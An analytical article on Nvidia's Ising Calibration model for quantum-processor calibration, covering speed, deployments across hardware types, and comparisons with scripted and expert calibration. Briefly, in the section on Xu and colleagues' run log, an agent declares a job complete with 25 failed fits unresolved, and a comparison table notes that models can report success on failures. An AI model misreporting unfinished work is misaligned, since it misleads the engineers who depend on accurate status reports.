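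Nvidia's page for the packaged version of Ising Calibration 1.5 lists tests on a DGX Spark and on data-centre graphics processors ranging from pairs of 48 GB L40S processors to the 288 GB GB300. In a July post, Nvidia says a compressed version can also run on a single gaming card, but the page lists no tests on gaming cards.

At four bits per parameter, the compressed version needs at least

$$31.3 \times 10^9 \times 0.5\ \text{bytes} \approx 16\ \text{GB}$$

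plus memory for the plots, the text and any parts of the model stored at higher precision. A DGX Spark has 128 GB, enough for either version and, with the compressed one, for a second language model to act as the agent.

Even if a laboratory runs Ising Calibration locally, data can leave the site when the agent uses a cloud model, which may receive the measured values, the chip design or even the plots. To keep everything in-house, the laboratory has to run both models on its own machines or restrict what the agent sends out. The Quantum Insider's *Aegiq Uses NVIDIA Ising AI for Photonic Quantum Computer Calibration* (2026) reports that Aegiq runs Ising Calibration on a DGX Spark on its premises.

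Nvidia notes on the model card that it measured the speed of version 1.5, but the card gives no figures. Memory speed sets a rough limit, as explained earlier, and a DGX Spark can supply about 273 GB per second:

| Model on a DGX Spark | Data read per token | Fastest speed | 300-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 6 GB | 45 tokens per second | 7 seconds |
| Version 1.5 | 63 GB | 4 tokens per second | 69 seconds |
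| Version 1.5, compressed | 16 GB | 17 tokens per second | 17 seconds |

These estimates assume one request at a time and ordinary token-by-token output, and they exclude the time needed to process the plot. Real speeds may be well below the limit. In a post on Nvidia's forum, *Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-NVFP4 on single DGX Spark*, a user reports 23.45 tokens per second for a different compressed model with about 12 billion active parameters. The same calculation gives a limit of 45 tokens per second for that model. If the compressed version 1.5 also reached about half its limit, a 300-token answer would take around 35 seconds.

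A status code needs only about 10 tokens, so the agent can ask for the code first and request a full analysis only if something looks wrong. That would cut the compressed model's output time to about a second.

The delay matters more for short experiments than for long ones. Yankelevich and colleagues report that their measurements took from a few seconds to tens of minutes. A 17-second answer adds less than 10% to a three-minute scan but more than quadruples the time for a five-second one. Reading one plot for each of 100 qubits would take nearly half an hour if the model handled them one at a time. A server can instead process several requests together, reading the model's weights once for all of them. Batching requests this way would help a company such as IQM, which uses agents to calibrate qubits in parallel, according to Ur Rehman (2026) in *IQM Introduces AI-Based Calibration for Scalable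 Quantum Systems*.

Leaving routine measurements to a script also saves time. The MIT agent set up an automated loop that took 200 measurements over 12 hours, adjusted the settings as it went, and skipped points that failed. The agent monitored the loop overnight and then investigated a few of the failures itself.

### Decisions that are too fast for the model

Ising Calibration is fast enough to use between experiments, but not while a quantum circuit is running. Even on a data-centre processor that reads 3,000 GB per second from memory, the uncompressed version 1.5 needs about 21 milliseconds to produce one token. A superconducting qubit with a relaxation time of 100 microseconds would have lost its state long before then. When a circuit's next gate depends on a measurement result, the control electronics must choose the gate.

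Error correction is also far too fast for the model. The more accurate Ising Decoding network, together with PyMatching, can process about 9,000 rounds of measurements in 21 milliseconds. The millisecond drift corrections described earlier likewise belong in the control electronics.

Smaller AI models can work much closer to the hardware. *Tightly Integrating a GPU and a QPU for Fast Calibration* describes a reinforcement-learning agent on an Nvidia Grace Hopper chip that adjusts drive and readout settings in real time, without having to write an explanation for each change. Ising Calibration could still review a plot of such a controller's corrections every few minutes. If the frequency kept jumping between two values, for instance, the agent could pause the processor and investigate the qubit.

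## Which quantum processors it has been used on

When Nvidia launched Ising Calibration in April 2026, it listed 12 organisations already using the model. Five build quantum computers: IQM with superconducting qubits, Atom Computing and Infleqtion with neutral atoms, IonQ with trapped ions, and EeroQ with electrons on liquid helium. Conductor Quantum and Q-CTRL make control software. The other five are research institutions: Academia Sinica in Taiwan, Fermilab, Harvard's engineering school, the Advanced Quantum Testbed at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and the UK's National Physical Laboratory.

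Staff from eight of the 12 also co-wrote the QCalEval paper, so most of the first users had helped Nvidia develop the benchmark. The press release doesn't describe how they used the model. Several of the 12 published their own announcements, and two companies that aren't on the list, Diraq and Aegiq, also describe using it. Most of these accounts explain how the model fits into a laboratory's software but don't measure its effect, though Aegiq gives one figure for staff time.

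| Hardware type | Named by Nvidia as a source of training information | QCalEval samples | Reported users | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting | yes | 198 | IQM, Fermilab, Berkeley Lab, Academia Sinica | integration at IQM, plot-reading tests at Fermilab, no scores |
| Neutral atom | yes | 30 | Atom Computing, Infleqtion, Harvard | Nvidia's list |
| Trapped ion | yes | 0 | IonQ | Nvidia's list |
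| Quantum dot | yes | 0 | Diraq | integration, no separate result for Ising |
| Electron on helium | yes | 15 | EeroQ, with Conductor Quantum | demonstration on a chip, no figures |
| Photonic | no | 0 | Aegiq | regular use, one figure for staff time |

The second column is based on Nvidia's launch posts for versions 1 and 1.5. For trapped ions and quantum dots, the zeros in the third column are a better guide than the second column to what version 1 was trained on.

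### Superconducting qubits at IQM and Fermilab

QCalEval covers superconducting processors far better than any other type. These processors need frequency, pulse, readout and coupler settings, and their plots range from simple curves to two-dimensional maps and scatter plots of readout points. Cao and colleagues cite IQM's paper on its Garnet processor as one source of the benchmark's real measurements.

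IQM (2026) announced on launch day that it had added AI agents to its existing calibration software. The agents use Ising models to inspect results from many qubits in parallel at each stage of calibration, which is different from measuring all the qubits at once.

IQM names no processor and gives no error rates or run times. It also doesn't explain what happens after an agent rejects a plot, or whether an engineer has to approve changes. IQM wants customers to be able to run a quantum computer without a specialist on site. One of its machines near Munich had already run for more than 100 days without anyone intervening in its calibration, so to show a benefit, IQM would need to compare the agents with its earlier software, for example on gate errors or how often a specialist had to step in.

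At Fermilab, researchers can use a copy of Ising Calibration that runs on the laboratory's own graphics processors. Northwestern University says one of its groups tested the model on charge jumps, which are sudden changes in the electric charge around a superconducting qubit. Each scan shows a wave-like pattern that shifts abruptly when a jump occurs. Scans without jumps were rare in the group's month of measurements, so the test also included simulated ones.

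The group reports that the model could identify jumps, distinguish clean scans from disturbed ones and flag anomalies, but it gives no scores. Nvidia had also used Northwestern's data to develop the training, so this was an easier test than one on plots from an unfamiliar device. General models already do fairly well on such plots. In QCalEval, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B each diagnosed 9 of the 12 charge-jump samples correctly.

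The test at Fermilab involved diagnosis, and Northwestern doesn't report that anyone changed a processor's settings based on the model's answers. Grace Bratrud, who leads the experiment, hopes the model will eventually detect jumps as they happen. Researchers could then watch a second qubit for other disturbances at the same time.

Two groups that have published detailed measurements of AI agents calibrating superconducting processors used models other than Ising Calibration. The MIT group used GPT-5.6 Sol, and Xu and colleagues, who worked on the 112-qubit chip, fine-tuned an open model. Xu and colleagues chose not to compare their model with Ising Calibration on QCalEval because the benchmark measures how well a model interprets one plot at a time, which is what Ising Calibration does, while their model handles another part of the calibration.

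### Q-CTRL's planned integration

Nvidia lists Q-CTRL as a current user, but Q-CTRL's post from the same day describes the integration mainly as a plan. In the post, *Beyond the "Big Model"*, Guilmart and Shih (2026) write that Q-CTRL is "looking forward to" combining its software with Nvidia's models, and that Ising Calibration "can provide" help with interpreting data.

They are wary of giving a large AI model full control of a quantum computer. Training data are scarce, especially for cases where something goes wrong, and such a model's mistakes can be hard to trace. They also think it wasteful to make an AI system infer physics that engineers already know. In Q-CTRL's product, Boulder Opal Scale Up, rules based on physics and control theory guide the decisions, and AI handles specific parts of the data analysis.

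Ising Calibration would read the plots and pass its interpretation to this decision software. A physics rule could then automatically reject an impossible value, such as a coherence time more than twice the relaxation time. Guilmart and Shih also suggest training the model on a customer's own hardware so that it can recognise unusual faults.

Their post does include measurements from a 21-qubit processor made by QuantWare. Boulder Opal set up the device in a few hours without human help or earlier calibration data. The device's single-qubit gates had a median fidelity of 99.88%, or 1.2 errors per 1,000 gates. Guilmart and Shih call this a twofold improvement in fidelity over expert operators. They presumably mean that the software halved the error rate, from about 2.4 per 1,000, since doubling the fidelity would imply that the experts' gates failed half the time.

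The software also got a qubit working after the operators had given up on it. Afterwards, the experimental team used a dashboard to check the software's decisions and the measurements behind them.

Guilmart and Shih credit these results to Boulder Opal and don't mention Ising in connection with them. They plan to try Ising on a machine run by Elevate Quantum. The 50-fold reduction in communication delays they also report comes from tests of NVQLink, Nvidia's fast connection between quantum control electronics and graphics processors.

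### Neutral atoms

A neutral-atom processor holds individual atoms in tightly focused laser beams called optical tweezers. Operators first adjust lasers and magnetic fields to collect a cloud of cold atoms, then balance the tweezers so that every atom sits in a similar trap. They must also tune the microwave or laser pulses that act as gates. For a two-qubit gate, a laser usually lifts the atoms briefly into a Rydberg state, in which an electron is far from the nucleus and neighbouring atoms interact strongly.

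Some neutral-atom results are camera images in which the trapped atoms appear as bright spots. Others are curves that resemble those from superconducting qubits. Of QCalEval's 30 neutral-atom samples, 11 come from Ramsey measurements, nine from loading the initial trap, six from tests of two-qubit gates, and two each from tweezer arrays and Rydberg spectroscopy.

The general models that Nvidia started from were better at diagnosing these plots than the superconducting ones. The totals below add up the scores that Cao and colleagues publish for each experiment family:

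| Model | Neutral atom | Superconducting | Electron on helium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (base of version 1) | 21 of 30 | 92 of 198 | 10 of 15 |
| Gemma 4 31B (base of version 1.5) | 22 of 30 | 118 of 198 | 11 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28 of 30 | 134 of 198 | 11 of 15 |

The neutral-atom samples may show more obvious failures. With only 30 samples, a score of 21 has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The same models also struggled to sort neutral-atom results into the benchmark's four general outcomes. All the general models scored below 10% on this question for six kinds of failed experiment, including distorted tweezers and low-contrast Ramsey fringes.

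These figures make it plausible that Ising Calibration can read common neutral-atom plots, but Cao and colleagues don't publish the model's own scores on them. There is even less evidence that it has been used on working machines. Nvidia names Atom Computing, Infleqtion and Harvard but doesn't say whether any of them has used the model's answers to tune a processor. Nvidia also lists Infleqtion as a user of Ising Decoding, so a report that the company uses "Ising" may not refer to calibration.

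### Trapped ions

Trapped-ion processors use electric fields to hold ions, which are charged atoms. Operators adjust electrode voltages to cancel stray fields, find the laser or microwave frequencies that drive each ion, and set the pulse times. Two-qubit gates usually work through the ions' shared vibrations, so operators must also measure the vibration frequencies.

The Rabi and Ramsey plots look familiar, but other plots are specific to this hardware. A frequency scan can show a central peak with a smaller peak, or sideband, on each side. At the lower sideband, the ion has to give up a unit of vibrational energy, so this peak nearly disappears when the ion is very cold. Physicists use the ratio of the two heights, $R$, to estimate the average number of units left:

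$$\bar{n} = \frac{R}{1-R}$$

If the lower sideband is 5% as high as the upper one, the average is about 0.05 units. A missing peak is therefore a sign of good cooling, whereas in many superconducting scans it means the experiment has failed. A model trained mainly on superconducting plots could easily misinterpret it.

IonQ is the only user on Nvidia's list that builds trapped-ion computers, and the press release gives no details of its work. QCalEval has no trapped-ion samples either, so the evidence for trapped ions is the weakest of the six hardware types. A laboratory that wants to use the model on them should start with its own labelled plots and check the sideband scans especially carefully.

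### Quantum dots

A quantum dot is a tiny region of a semiconductor chip that can hold one or a few electrons, and the qubit is often the spin of one of these electrons. Voltages on nearby metal electrodes, called gates, create the dots and control how many electrons they hold. These gates are physical parts of the chip, unlike the gates of a quantum program. The operator first finds voltages at which the dots form, then adjusts the voltages until each dot has the right number of electrons.

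The main plot is a charge stability map, with one electrode's voltage on each axis. Lines mark the voltages at which an electron enters or leaves a dot, and the number of electrons in each dot stays fixed between the lines. With two dots, the lines form a honeycomb, and the operator might look for the cell with exactly one electron in each dot. If a line is too faint to see, the electron count can be wrong.

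Each electrode also affects neighbouring dots. Suppose raising electrode 1 by 10 millivolts shifts the second dot as much as raising electrode 2 by 2 millivolts. To change only the first dot, the software has to lower electrode 2 by 2 millivolts whenever it raises electrode 1 by 10. The slopes of the lines on the map give these ratios, so a general description of the pattern is not precise enough to be useful.

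Diraq, which builds qubits in silicon, reports using Ising Calibration to analyse charge stability maps and identify working qubits. Its physicists previously spent hours labelling this data by hand. The company's account doesn't include accuracy figures for the model or how often a physicist still has to correct it.

Diraq compares the year of an expert's time needed for manual calibration with the few days it now needs to train calibration models. This comparison doesn't isolate what Ising Calibration contributed, because training a model is only one part of calibrating a processor. In May 2025, 11 months before the first release of Ising, Diraq had also already installed the Nvidia computer that runs these models.

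### Electrons on helium

EeroQ traps electrons above the surface of liquid helium and moves them with voltages on electrodes underneath. Operators have to find the voltages that load electrons, hold them in place and let them pass from one region to another.

QCalEval's 15 samples for this hardware all come from pinch-off measurements, which find the voltage where a narrow channel closes to electrons. In a good plot, the signal changes sharply at that voltage. If the plot shows only noise, the operator has to repeat the measurement or widen the voltage range. Engineers use similar measurements on quantum dots, so these samples may be the closest that version 1's training came to quantum dots.

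In April 2026, EeroQ and Conductor Quantum demonstrated an AI agent on a real electron-on-helium chip. EeroQ and Conductor (2026) state that they connected "NVIDIA Ising" to the experiment. They don't specify which Ising product, but it was probably Ising Calibration, because the other one does error correction. The setup also used Conductor Quantum's own AI models, and the companies don't explain how the work was divided between those models and Ising.

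The agent ran a Sommer-Tanner measurement, which detects electrons on helium. An alternating voltage pushes the electrons back and forth, and their movement produces a tiny signal on a nearby electrode. The agent changed the voltages to move electrons between two regions of the chip, then used the signal to check whether it had trapped them. It repeated the experiment with different settings, then plotted and saved the results.

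A person started the run with a single request in plain English, and nobody intervened after that, according to Conductor Quantum's *The autonomous quantum lab*. The company calls the work "a proof of concept", but also places it at the highest of three levels of laboratory automation, where an agent designs experiments and fixes failures. That rating seems generous, because the two companies describe an agent running an established measurement at different settings, and neither gives an example of a failure the agent fixed.

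Neither company reports a success rate, a run time or a comparison with an ordinary script, which could also have stepped through a list of voltages. The demonstration shows that an agent using Ising can operate this kind of chip, but not how reliably the model reads the plots.

The agent also didn't tune any quantum gates. Electron-on-helium hardware is at a much earlier stage than superconducting hardware, so there is less to calibrate. In June 2026, EeroQ (2026) announced the first strong coupling between a microwave photon and a charge qubit made from an electron on helium. Strong coupling means the photon and qubit exchange energy faster than they lose it. Superconducting processors already use interactions between qubits and microwaves for routine readout.

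### Aegiq's photonic computer

Aegiq uses Ising Calibration in the day-to-day maintenance of its first quantum computer, Artemis, at the UK's National Quantum Computing Centre. Artemis is a photonic machine, meaning that its qubits are particles of light, which it produces with quantum dots.

Each source has to deliver photons often (brightness), rarely deliver more than one at a time (purity), and produce photons that closely resemble each other (indistinguishability). The operator tunes the laser power, the wavelength and the voltage applied to the source.

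Physicists usually measure purity by splitting the light between two detectors and plotting a histogram of the delays between their clicks. A single photon can't trigger both detectors, so the peak at zero delay should be nearly absent. The purity is

$$P = 1 - \frac{A_0}{A_{\text{side}}}$$

where $A_0$ is the area of the central peak and $A_{\text{side}}$ is the average area of the peaks beside it. If the central peak is 2% as large as its neighbours, the purity is 98%. As in a cold ion's sideband scan, the missing peak is the desired result.

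The best settings for one requirement may be poor for another, so somebody has to decide which balance is better for the machine's work. Suppose a different laser power raises a source's brightness from 20% to 25% but lowers its purity from 99% to 96%. For a calculation that needs four photons at once, the brighter setting supplies them about 2.4 times as often, because $(0.25/0.20)^4 \approx 2.4$. But if purity is treated as the share of photons that arrive without an extra one, about 15% of those attempts would contain an extra photon, compared with 4% at the original setting.

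Aegiq runs the model on its local DGX Spark as part of a system of agents that plan and run experiments. A user can ask the system to check a source, search for the best balance of laser power, wavelength and voltage, or look for improvements near the current settings. The system then plans a series of measurements, analyses the results and chooses what to do next. Separate software limits the values the agents can set on the hardware.

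In an account republished by The Quantum Insider, Aegiq says the model worked well without extra training. Nvidia doesn't name photonic hardware among its training sources, and QCalEval has no photonic samples, but peaks and dips may be similar enough across hardware types for the model to read them, especially if the prompt explains what a good result looks like. Aegiq doesn't publish the model's accuracy, so it's unclear whether the repeated measurements and limits on settings also compensated for some misreadings.

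Aegiq reports that the system cut weekly engineering time to a third and that people without specialist training can now run the calibration. It does not give the original number of hours, the length of the trial or how often a specialist still had to help. Aegiq also says that Artemis reached its performance targets, but gives no values for brightness, purity or indistinguishability.

The comparison is with tuning by hand, so the time saving comes from the whole automated system. An optimiser adjusting the same three settings might have saved much of that time without a vision-language model. Aegiq argues that conventional algorithms struggle to interpret the data and balance the competing requirements, but doesn't report a comparison with one. Aegiq has deployed the system only on the photon sources and hopes to extend it to other components.

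## Comparing time and results with manual and scripted calibration

Nvidia has published no measurement to support its claim that Ising Calibration cuts calibration time "from days to hours". The April press release doesn't specify the processor, number of qubits or set of experiments. Nvidia also doesn't specify whether the "days" refer to manual or scripted calibration. Nvidia's launch post and the July post on version 1.5 include benchmark scores but no calibration times. The closest thing to a baseline is the Ising product page's description of current methods as "relying on human intervention or simple algorithms", which covers almost everything laboratories do now.

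Without a baseline, the claimed speedup could be, for example, a factor of 2.4 (from two days to 20 hours) or 60 (from five days to two hours).

The press release refers to "continuous calibration", which suggests retuning a working processor. Scripts already do that in hours, and a full recalibration of IQM's 20-qubit machine near Munich takes only 100 minutes. "Days" fits bring-up better. Google's scripts took about 36 hours to bring up a 53-qubit processor in 2019, and Yankelevich and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher needs about a week to characterise a set of frequency-tunable qubits. Nvidia's figure of days is therefore plausible for bring-up by hand but would be surprising for retuning by script.

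Aegiq's figure for staff time appears to be the only before-and-after comparison that a user of Ising Calibration has published. The closest controlled evidence comes from other AI systems.

### 108 of 112 qubits in 4.7 hours

The most detailed comparison is the Vibe Calibration study, in which Xu and colleagues had an AI agent and human experts characterise the same 112-qubit superconducting processor. The agent was the coding program Claude Code, running on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that the researchers had fine-tuned. It followed written procedures called skills, which contain measurement commands, criteria for accepting a result, and instructions for handling failed measurements.

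Xu and colleagues developed the skills in stages. They started with a single fixed-frequency qubit, and an expert reviewed every plot. On a 16-qubit chip, the agent worked alone until it met an unknown error, then asked a remote expert for help, and the researchers added the solution to the skills. After that, they moved to the 112-qubit chip, which has the same architecture. They trained the model on 120 operator-approved steps, each with about 30 messages of preceding context.

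The full run took 4.7 hours: 1.2 for checking the wiring and readout lines, 3.1 for calibrating the qubits, and 0.4 for the final coherence measurements and report. The first stage included time for reconnecting cables by hand, although Xu and colleagues describe the run as free of human intervention. They estimate that an expert would have needed 18 to 24 hours, about four to five times as long.

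That figure is an estimate, but Xu and colleagues also timed an expert on 16 randomly chosen qubits. The expert took 3.8 hours (14.3 minutes per qubit), and the agent took 0.6 hours (2.3 minutes per qubit). At the expert's pace, 112 qubits would take about 27 hours, so the estimate for the whole chip doesn't look inflated, although this timing comes from one expert on one occasion.

The two sets of results agreed within measurement uncertainty on 14 of the 16 qubits. On the other two, the agent and the expert chose different readout amplitudes. Xu and colleagues report that the agent's choice gave slightly higher gate fidelity, but give no figures.

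Across the whole chip, the results were less even:

| | Expert | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 18 to 24 hours (estimated) | 4.7 hours |
| Qubits with a valid $T_1$ fit | 112 | 108 |
| Median $T_1$ | 95.7 microseconds | 96.2 microseconds |
| Qubits with a valid Ramsey coherence time | 110 | 102 |
| Median Ramsey coherence time | 14.4 microseconds | 7.9 microseconds |

The close match in $T_1$ is weak evidence of good calibration. $T_1$ depends mainly on the chip and its surroundings, and a slightly wrong π pulse still produces a curve that decays at the right rate.

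The coherence time depends much more on how well the qubit is tuned. The expert set each qubit to its flux sweet spot, while the agent only came close. Under the decay curve that Xu and colleagues fitted, a typical qubit would lose about 2% of its coherence in an idle microsecond at the agent's settings and about 1% at the expert's. Xu and colleagues call the difference "an operating-point choice rather than a coherence deficit of the device", but finding the best operating point is part of calibration. The expert's estimated 18 to 24 hours and the agent's 4.7 hours therefore produced results of different quality.

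In the 16-qubit comparison, coherence times did not differ statistically significantly between the agent and the expert. The two may have used more similar flux settings there, or 16 qubits may have been too few to reveal a difference.

Xu and colleagues also ran the agent three times on eight qubits, switching the whole system off and on between runs. The frequencies agreed to within 120 kHz. The strength of the π pulse varied by 0.012. The agent accepts values from 0.1 to 0.5, so this variation is between 2.4% and 12% of the setting. Part of it may reflect real changes in the electronics after a restart. If none of it does, a 2.4% error alone would add about 9 errors per 10,000 gates, which matches the median single-qubit error rate on IQM's Garnet.

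Later steps in a full calibration would correct such an error, but the agent's sequence ended with the Ramsey measurement. It did not include DRAG correction or fine adjustment of the pulse strength. It also left out two-qubit gates, although a chip with this layout has roughly 200 couplers. Xu and colleagues list these steps as future work and publish no gate errors for the processor. The 4.7 hours therefore cover only basic characterisation of single qubits, and the processor would need considerably more work before it could run programs.

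### An agent with good scripts

The agent accepted or rejected most results by numerical criteria. It stored a fitted value only if the fit had an R-squared above 0.9, and it required a peak or dip to stand out from the noise by at least three standard deviations. Even for flux maps, which a physicist would normally judge by eye, the system used an algorithm that found the brightest points at each flux setting, joined them into smooth curves, and rejected curves with the wrong shape.

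Xu and colleagues chose this approach over having the model interpret screenshots. Their study is therefore evidence for using an agent to direct good scripts, but it provides little evidence about the value of a model that reads plots.

The agent's contribution is also hard to separate from that of the scripts. Xu and colleagues attribute the speed-up mainly to running without breaks and diagnosing problems quickly. A script can also run without breaks, but they didn't time one on its own. If the agent took 2.3 minutes to do the measurements and calculations for one qubit, a script that made the same measurements should take no longer.

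The agent's part in calibration could be small, as in the published log of a run on the 112-qubit chip. Scripts had already set the flux for each qubit, a slow step that is not in the log. A user then told the agent to run the existing scripts and not write its own. The agent ran five in a fixed order, which an ordinary program could also have done.

In this run, all 25 qubits in one group failed the Ramsey fit. The agent sensibly suggested a shorter scan but couldn't transfer its new script to the control computer. After several attempts, it declared the job complete with the failures unresolved. Xu and colleagues attribute the failed fits to the readout or other hardware and say that such cases still need a person. The log records 103 valid $T_1$ fits and 83 valid Ramsey fits, fewer than the 108 and 102 in the main results, and Xu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

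They claim no precise time saving for a second application, where the agent characterised 14 readout lines, because an experienced engineer concentrating on the task could also have worked efficiently. The benefit was that an operator without specialist training could do the job.

Xu and colleagues considered using Nvidia's agent blueprint as a comparison but decided against it. As of May 2026, the public version contained general instructions for planning and retrying experiments, but its reference folder was empty and its sample experiments produced simulated data. A laboratory would have to add its own procedures and hardware connections before timing the blueprint on a processor.

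### A chip that nobody had measured

The MIT chip in Yankelevich and colleagues' case study was a harder test of adaptability because nobody had measured it before. It has six unconnected qubits, four with fixed frequencies and two with tunable ones. The agent started with only the chip's design targets. The MIT researchers ran the experiments. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol powered the agent, advised on the software and published the study.

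The agent first had to find the six resonators, which appeared as dips smaller than the fluctuations in the background. It picked out six evenly spaced features and concluded that they matched the design. It then scanned each one at a range of powers to confirm that a qubit was attached, and fitted a final scan. According to timestamps on the published plots, the final scan came 11 minutes after the first wide scan, though there may have been earlier attempts that were not published.

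The agent needed help with only four of the 40 target measurements on the fixed-frequency qubits. For the first qubit it found a frequency of 3.803 GHz, a $T_1$ of 32 microseconds and a coherence time of 59 microseconds, which is just below the physical limit of twice $T_1$.

Yankelevich and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher needs about a day to calibrate a set of fixed-frequency qubits. They don't give the agent's total time, but report that "anecdotally" agents take longer than experienced researchers, even when they reach the right settings. The agents often pursued a wrong explanation or overlooked an obvious physical cause. Adding more agents wouldn't speed up calibration, because the measurements on a chip run one after another and limit the speed.

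The benefit was that the researchers spent less of their time on calibration. An agent can measure overnight or while they do something else, and one refrigerator can hold several chips. A calibration can therefore take longer overall but require fewer hours of an expert's attention. Nvidia's phrase "from days to hours" could refer to either total time or expert time.

The agent needed repeated help with the tunable qubit that had the faint signal. Even the final map had two unexpected features, an unexplained line crossing near 4.8 GHz and a lopsided shape. Deciding whether such features matter to the planned experiment takes experience.

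This agent looked at plots, and Yankelevich and colleagues noticed that newer models were better at reading them. But the agent also had the raw data, and on the faint qubit it checked individual traces for peaks, which seemed to help somewhat. The study therefore can't show how much of the agent's success came from reading plots.

If the months the group spent preparing the agent's instructions amounted to 400 hours of work, and the agent then saved a researcher eight hours per chip, the group would have to measure 50 chips to recover the time. That is realistic for a group that regularly makes many similar chips, but not for one that builds a single processor.

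### Experiments written on request

Li, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Assisted Superconducting Qubit Experiments*, used a language model to write measurement code. Their system, HAL, runs on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. One part of HAL plans the next step and another writes a program for it. The program operates the instruments and returns a short message such as "Found 4 resonators". The measured numbers stay inside the programs because long lists of decimals often confuse language models. HAL also doesn't need to read plots.

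In the first demonstration, a user asked HAL to find eight resonators but deliberately gave it a frequency range that contained only four. HAL found those four, and the user then told it to widen the range. It found all eight, scanned each one more finely and fitted the results. The whole process took about five minutes. The demonstration doesn't show whether HAL would have widened the range without being told.

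The second demonstration started from a journal article about readout leakage, which occurs when measuring a qubit knocks it out of its two working states. A chatbot extracted the procedure from the article, and HAL adapted it to the laboratory's equipment and ran it in about three minutes. The measured leakage rate was 12.4% per readout, with an uncertainty of 1.7 percentage points. The qubit was already calibrated, and the user supplied its settings.

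Both times are for a user who had prepared the prompts in advance. Li and colleagues don't report how long either task takes a person or a script, although their control software includes automatic tune-up scripts that could have served as a comparison. The results show that a language model can quickly produce code for an experiment the laboratory has never run, but not that it calibrates a processor faster than a person or a script. HAL also depends heavily on documents about the laboratory's instruments and procedures, which somebody has to collect.

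### Manual, scripted and model-assisted calibration

In practice the three approaches overlap. Physicists working by hand use fitting software, and an agent usually calls scripts. The table compares them by who or what judges the results:

| | Manual | Scripted | Model-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per step | measurement time plus minutes of an expert's attention | measurement time plus seconds of processing | measurement time plus seconds to a minute or more per answer |
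| Numerical precision | high with a fit, low by eye | high if the assumed curve is right | high if the number comes from a fit, low if the model reads it from an image |
| Unfamiliar failures | an expert can investigate, but may be slow | the script stops or stores a wrong value | the model may recognise the problem, but can also report success |
| Set-up work | years of training for each expert | code and limits for each design | the same code, plus prompts, examples and tools |
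| Running cost | expert salaries and idle machine time | very low | computing and some supervision |
| Auditability | depends on the expert's notes | the same data give the same decision | good if the system logs every plot, prompt and reply, but replies can vary |

Running a language model usually costs little compared with an expert's time. Each of HAL's demonstrations used on the order of 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens. Setting up the model costs more, and a fine-tuned agent may need further set-up when the laboratory changes chips. Xu and colleagues gave their agent written instructions for a different 16-qubit chip, and it followed them fully in five of six sessions. They had also trained the same base model on a different dataset of short facts and rules from the same calibration records. That version didn't fully follow the new instructions in any of its five sessions,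 and in some it went back to the old chip's procedure.

### Retuning, bring-up and fault diagnosis

For routine retuning, a good script is the best choice because it can use a dependency graph like Google's to find the few values that have drifted. Having a model read every plot would add delay and occasional mistakes to a job that already runs unattended. A model is more useful for giving a second opinion when a script's checks fail, or for reviewing a sample of the plots that pass.

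*QMClaw* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a calibration system designed around this principle. The system uses fixed rules to choose routine steps, and a second layer of patterns from past calibration records, such as alternating between a frequency scan and a pulse calibration. It consults a language model only when neither layer covers the situation. If the same problem recurs and the model's solution passes validation, it becomes a new rule, so the system uses the model less often over time. Fan and colleagues argue that using a language model for every decision on a large processor would be too slow and expensive, and would make decisions less predictable and harder to audit.

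A model can help more during first bring-up because scripts fail more often. Suppose a script calibrates 101 of 112 qubits and an expert needs 14.3 minutes for each of the other 11, the pace in Xu and colleagues' test. The expert's work takes 2.6 hours, and a model that resolved half the failures would save 1.3. On an unfamiliar design where the script fails on 56 qubits, the same model would save about 6.7 hours. Missed failures also do the most damage during bring-up, so scripts should check the model's answers and an expert should be available.

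An expert should lead the diagnosis of unusual faults. The agent in Xu and colleagues' log couldn't resolve the failed Ramsey group, and the MIT agent needed help when the signal was faint. Ising Calibration has even less information than those agents, since it receives only the plot and the prompt. But it can sort thousands of plots and show the expert the strangest ones first, which could save time even if some of its labels are wrong.

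Companies that use Ising Calibration tend to combine it with their existing calibration tools. Ur Rehman describes IQM's agents as "augmenting rather than replacing" its calibration system, and Quantum Computing Report describes Q-CTRL's approach similarly. This is common because fits, fixed rules and models miss different failures.

### A fair test

A laboratory could measure what Ising Calibration contributes by calibrating one processor in four ways:

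| Method | What chooses the next step | What judges the results |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | a physicist | the physicist, with fitting software |
| Script | a dependency graph | fits and numerical checks |
| Agent without Ising Calibration | a language model that receives no plots | the same fits and checks |
| Agent with Ising Calibration | the same language model | the same fits and checks, plus Ising Calibration's answers |

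The difference between the last two methods shows how much Ising Calibration contributes, and the difference between the script and the agent without Ising Calibration shows how much the agent contributes. A fifth run could replace Ising Calibration with the original Gemma 4 31B to show whether Nvidia's training makes a difference on a real processor.

The comparison needs a good script, because even a weak agent would look impressive next to one that stops at the first bad fit. The script should measure qubits in parallel, retry failed scans with wider ranges, go back to earlier steps when necessary, and reject impossible values.

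The agent should also keep its numerical checks in both runs. *Self-Specializing Vision-Language Transmon Chip Calibration in a Physics-Grounded Environment* (Tripathy and Krishnan, 2026) compared a vision-language agent with and without plots on simulated chips. Removing the plots did no harm when the measurement software also returned the fit quality, recommended values and a short summary. Without that information, the plots raised the agent's score for recovering the chip's parameters by 0.16 and prevented runs in which it recovered nothing. A test without numerical checks would therefore exaggerate the value of reading plots. The result also suggests that Ising Calibration might add little to a system with thorough checks, although real processors produce faults that a simulator may leave out.

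Every method needs the same starting state. To test bring-up, the laboratory can delete all stored settings except the design values, without warming up the chip. To test retuning, it can restore settings from a week earlier or shift some of them by known amounts. It also has to delete the agent's notes from earlier runs, and the expert should be someone who hasn't worked on that chip.

Drift makes it impossible to repeat exactly the same conditions. Tripathy and Krishnan could freeze a simulated chip and try two strategies on identical copies, but on hardware a laboratory can only repeat the runs and average the results. With four methods, it could run four rounds, starting with a different method each time. It would need a new expert for each round, since the same person would get faster with practice.

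The laboratory should record how many hours the processor was out of use and how many hours people spent working on it. Both figures should include cable changes and any time an expert had to step in to fix a problem. The results should list set-up time separately, because the laboratory does the set-up once and that time is spread over every later calibration.

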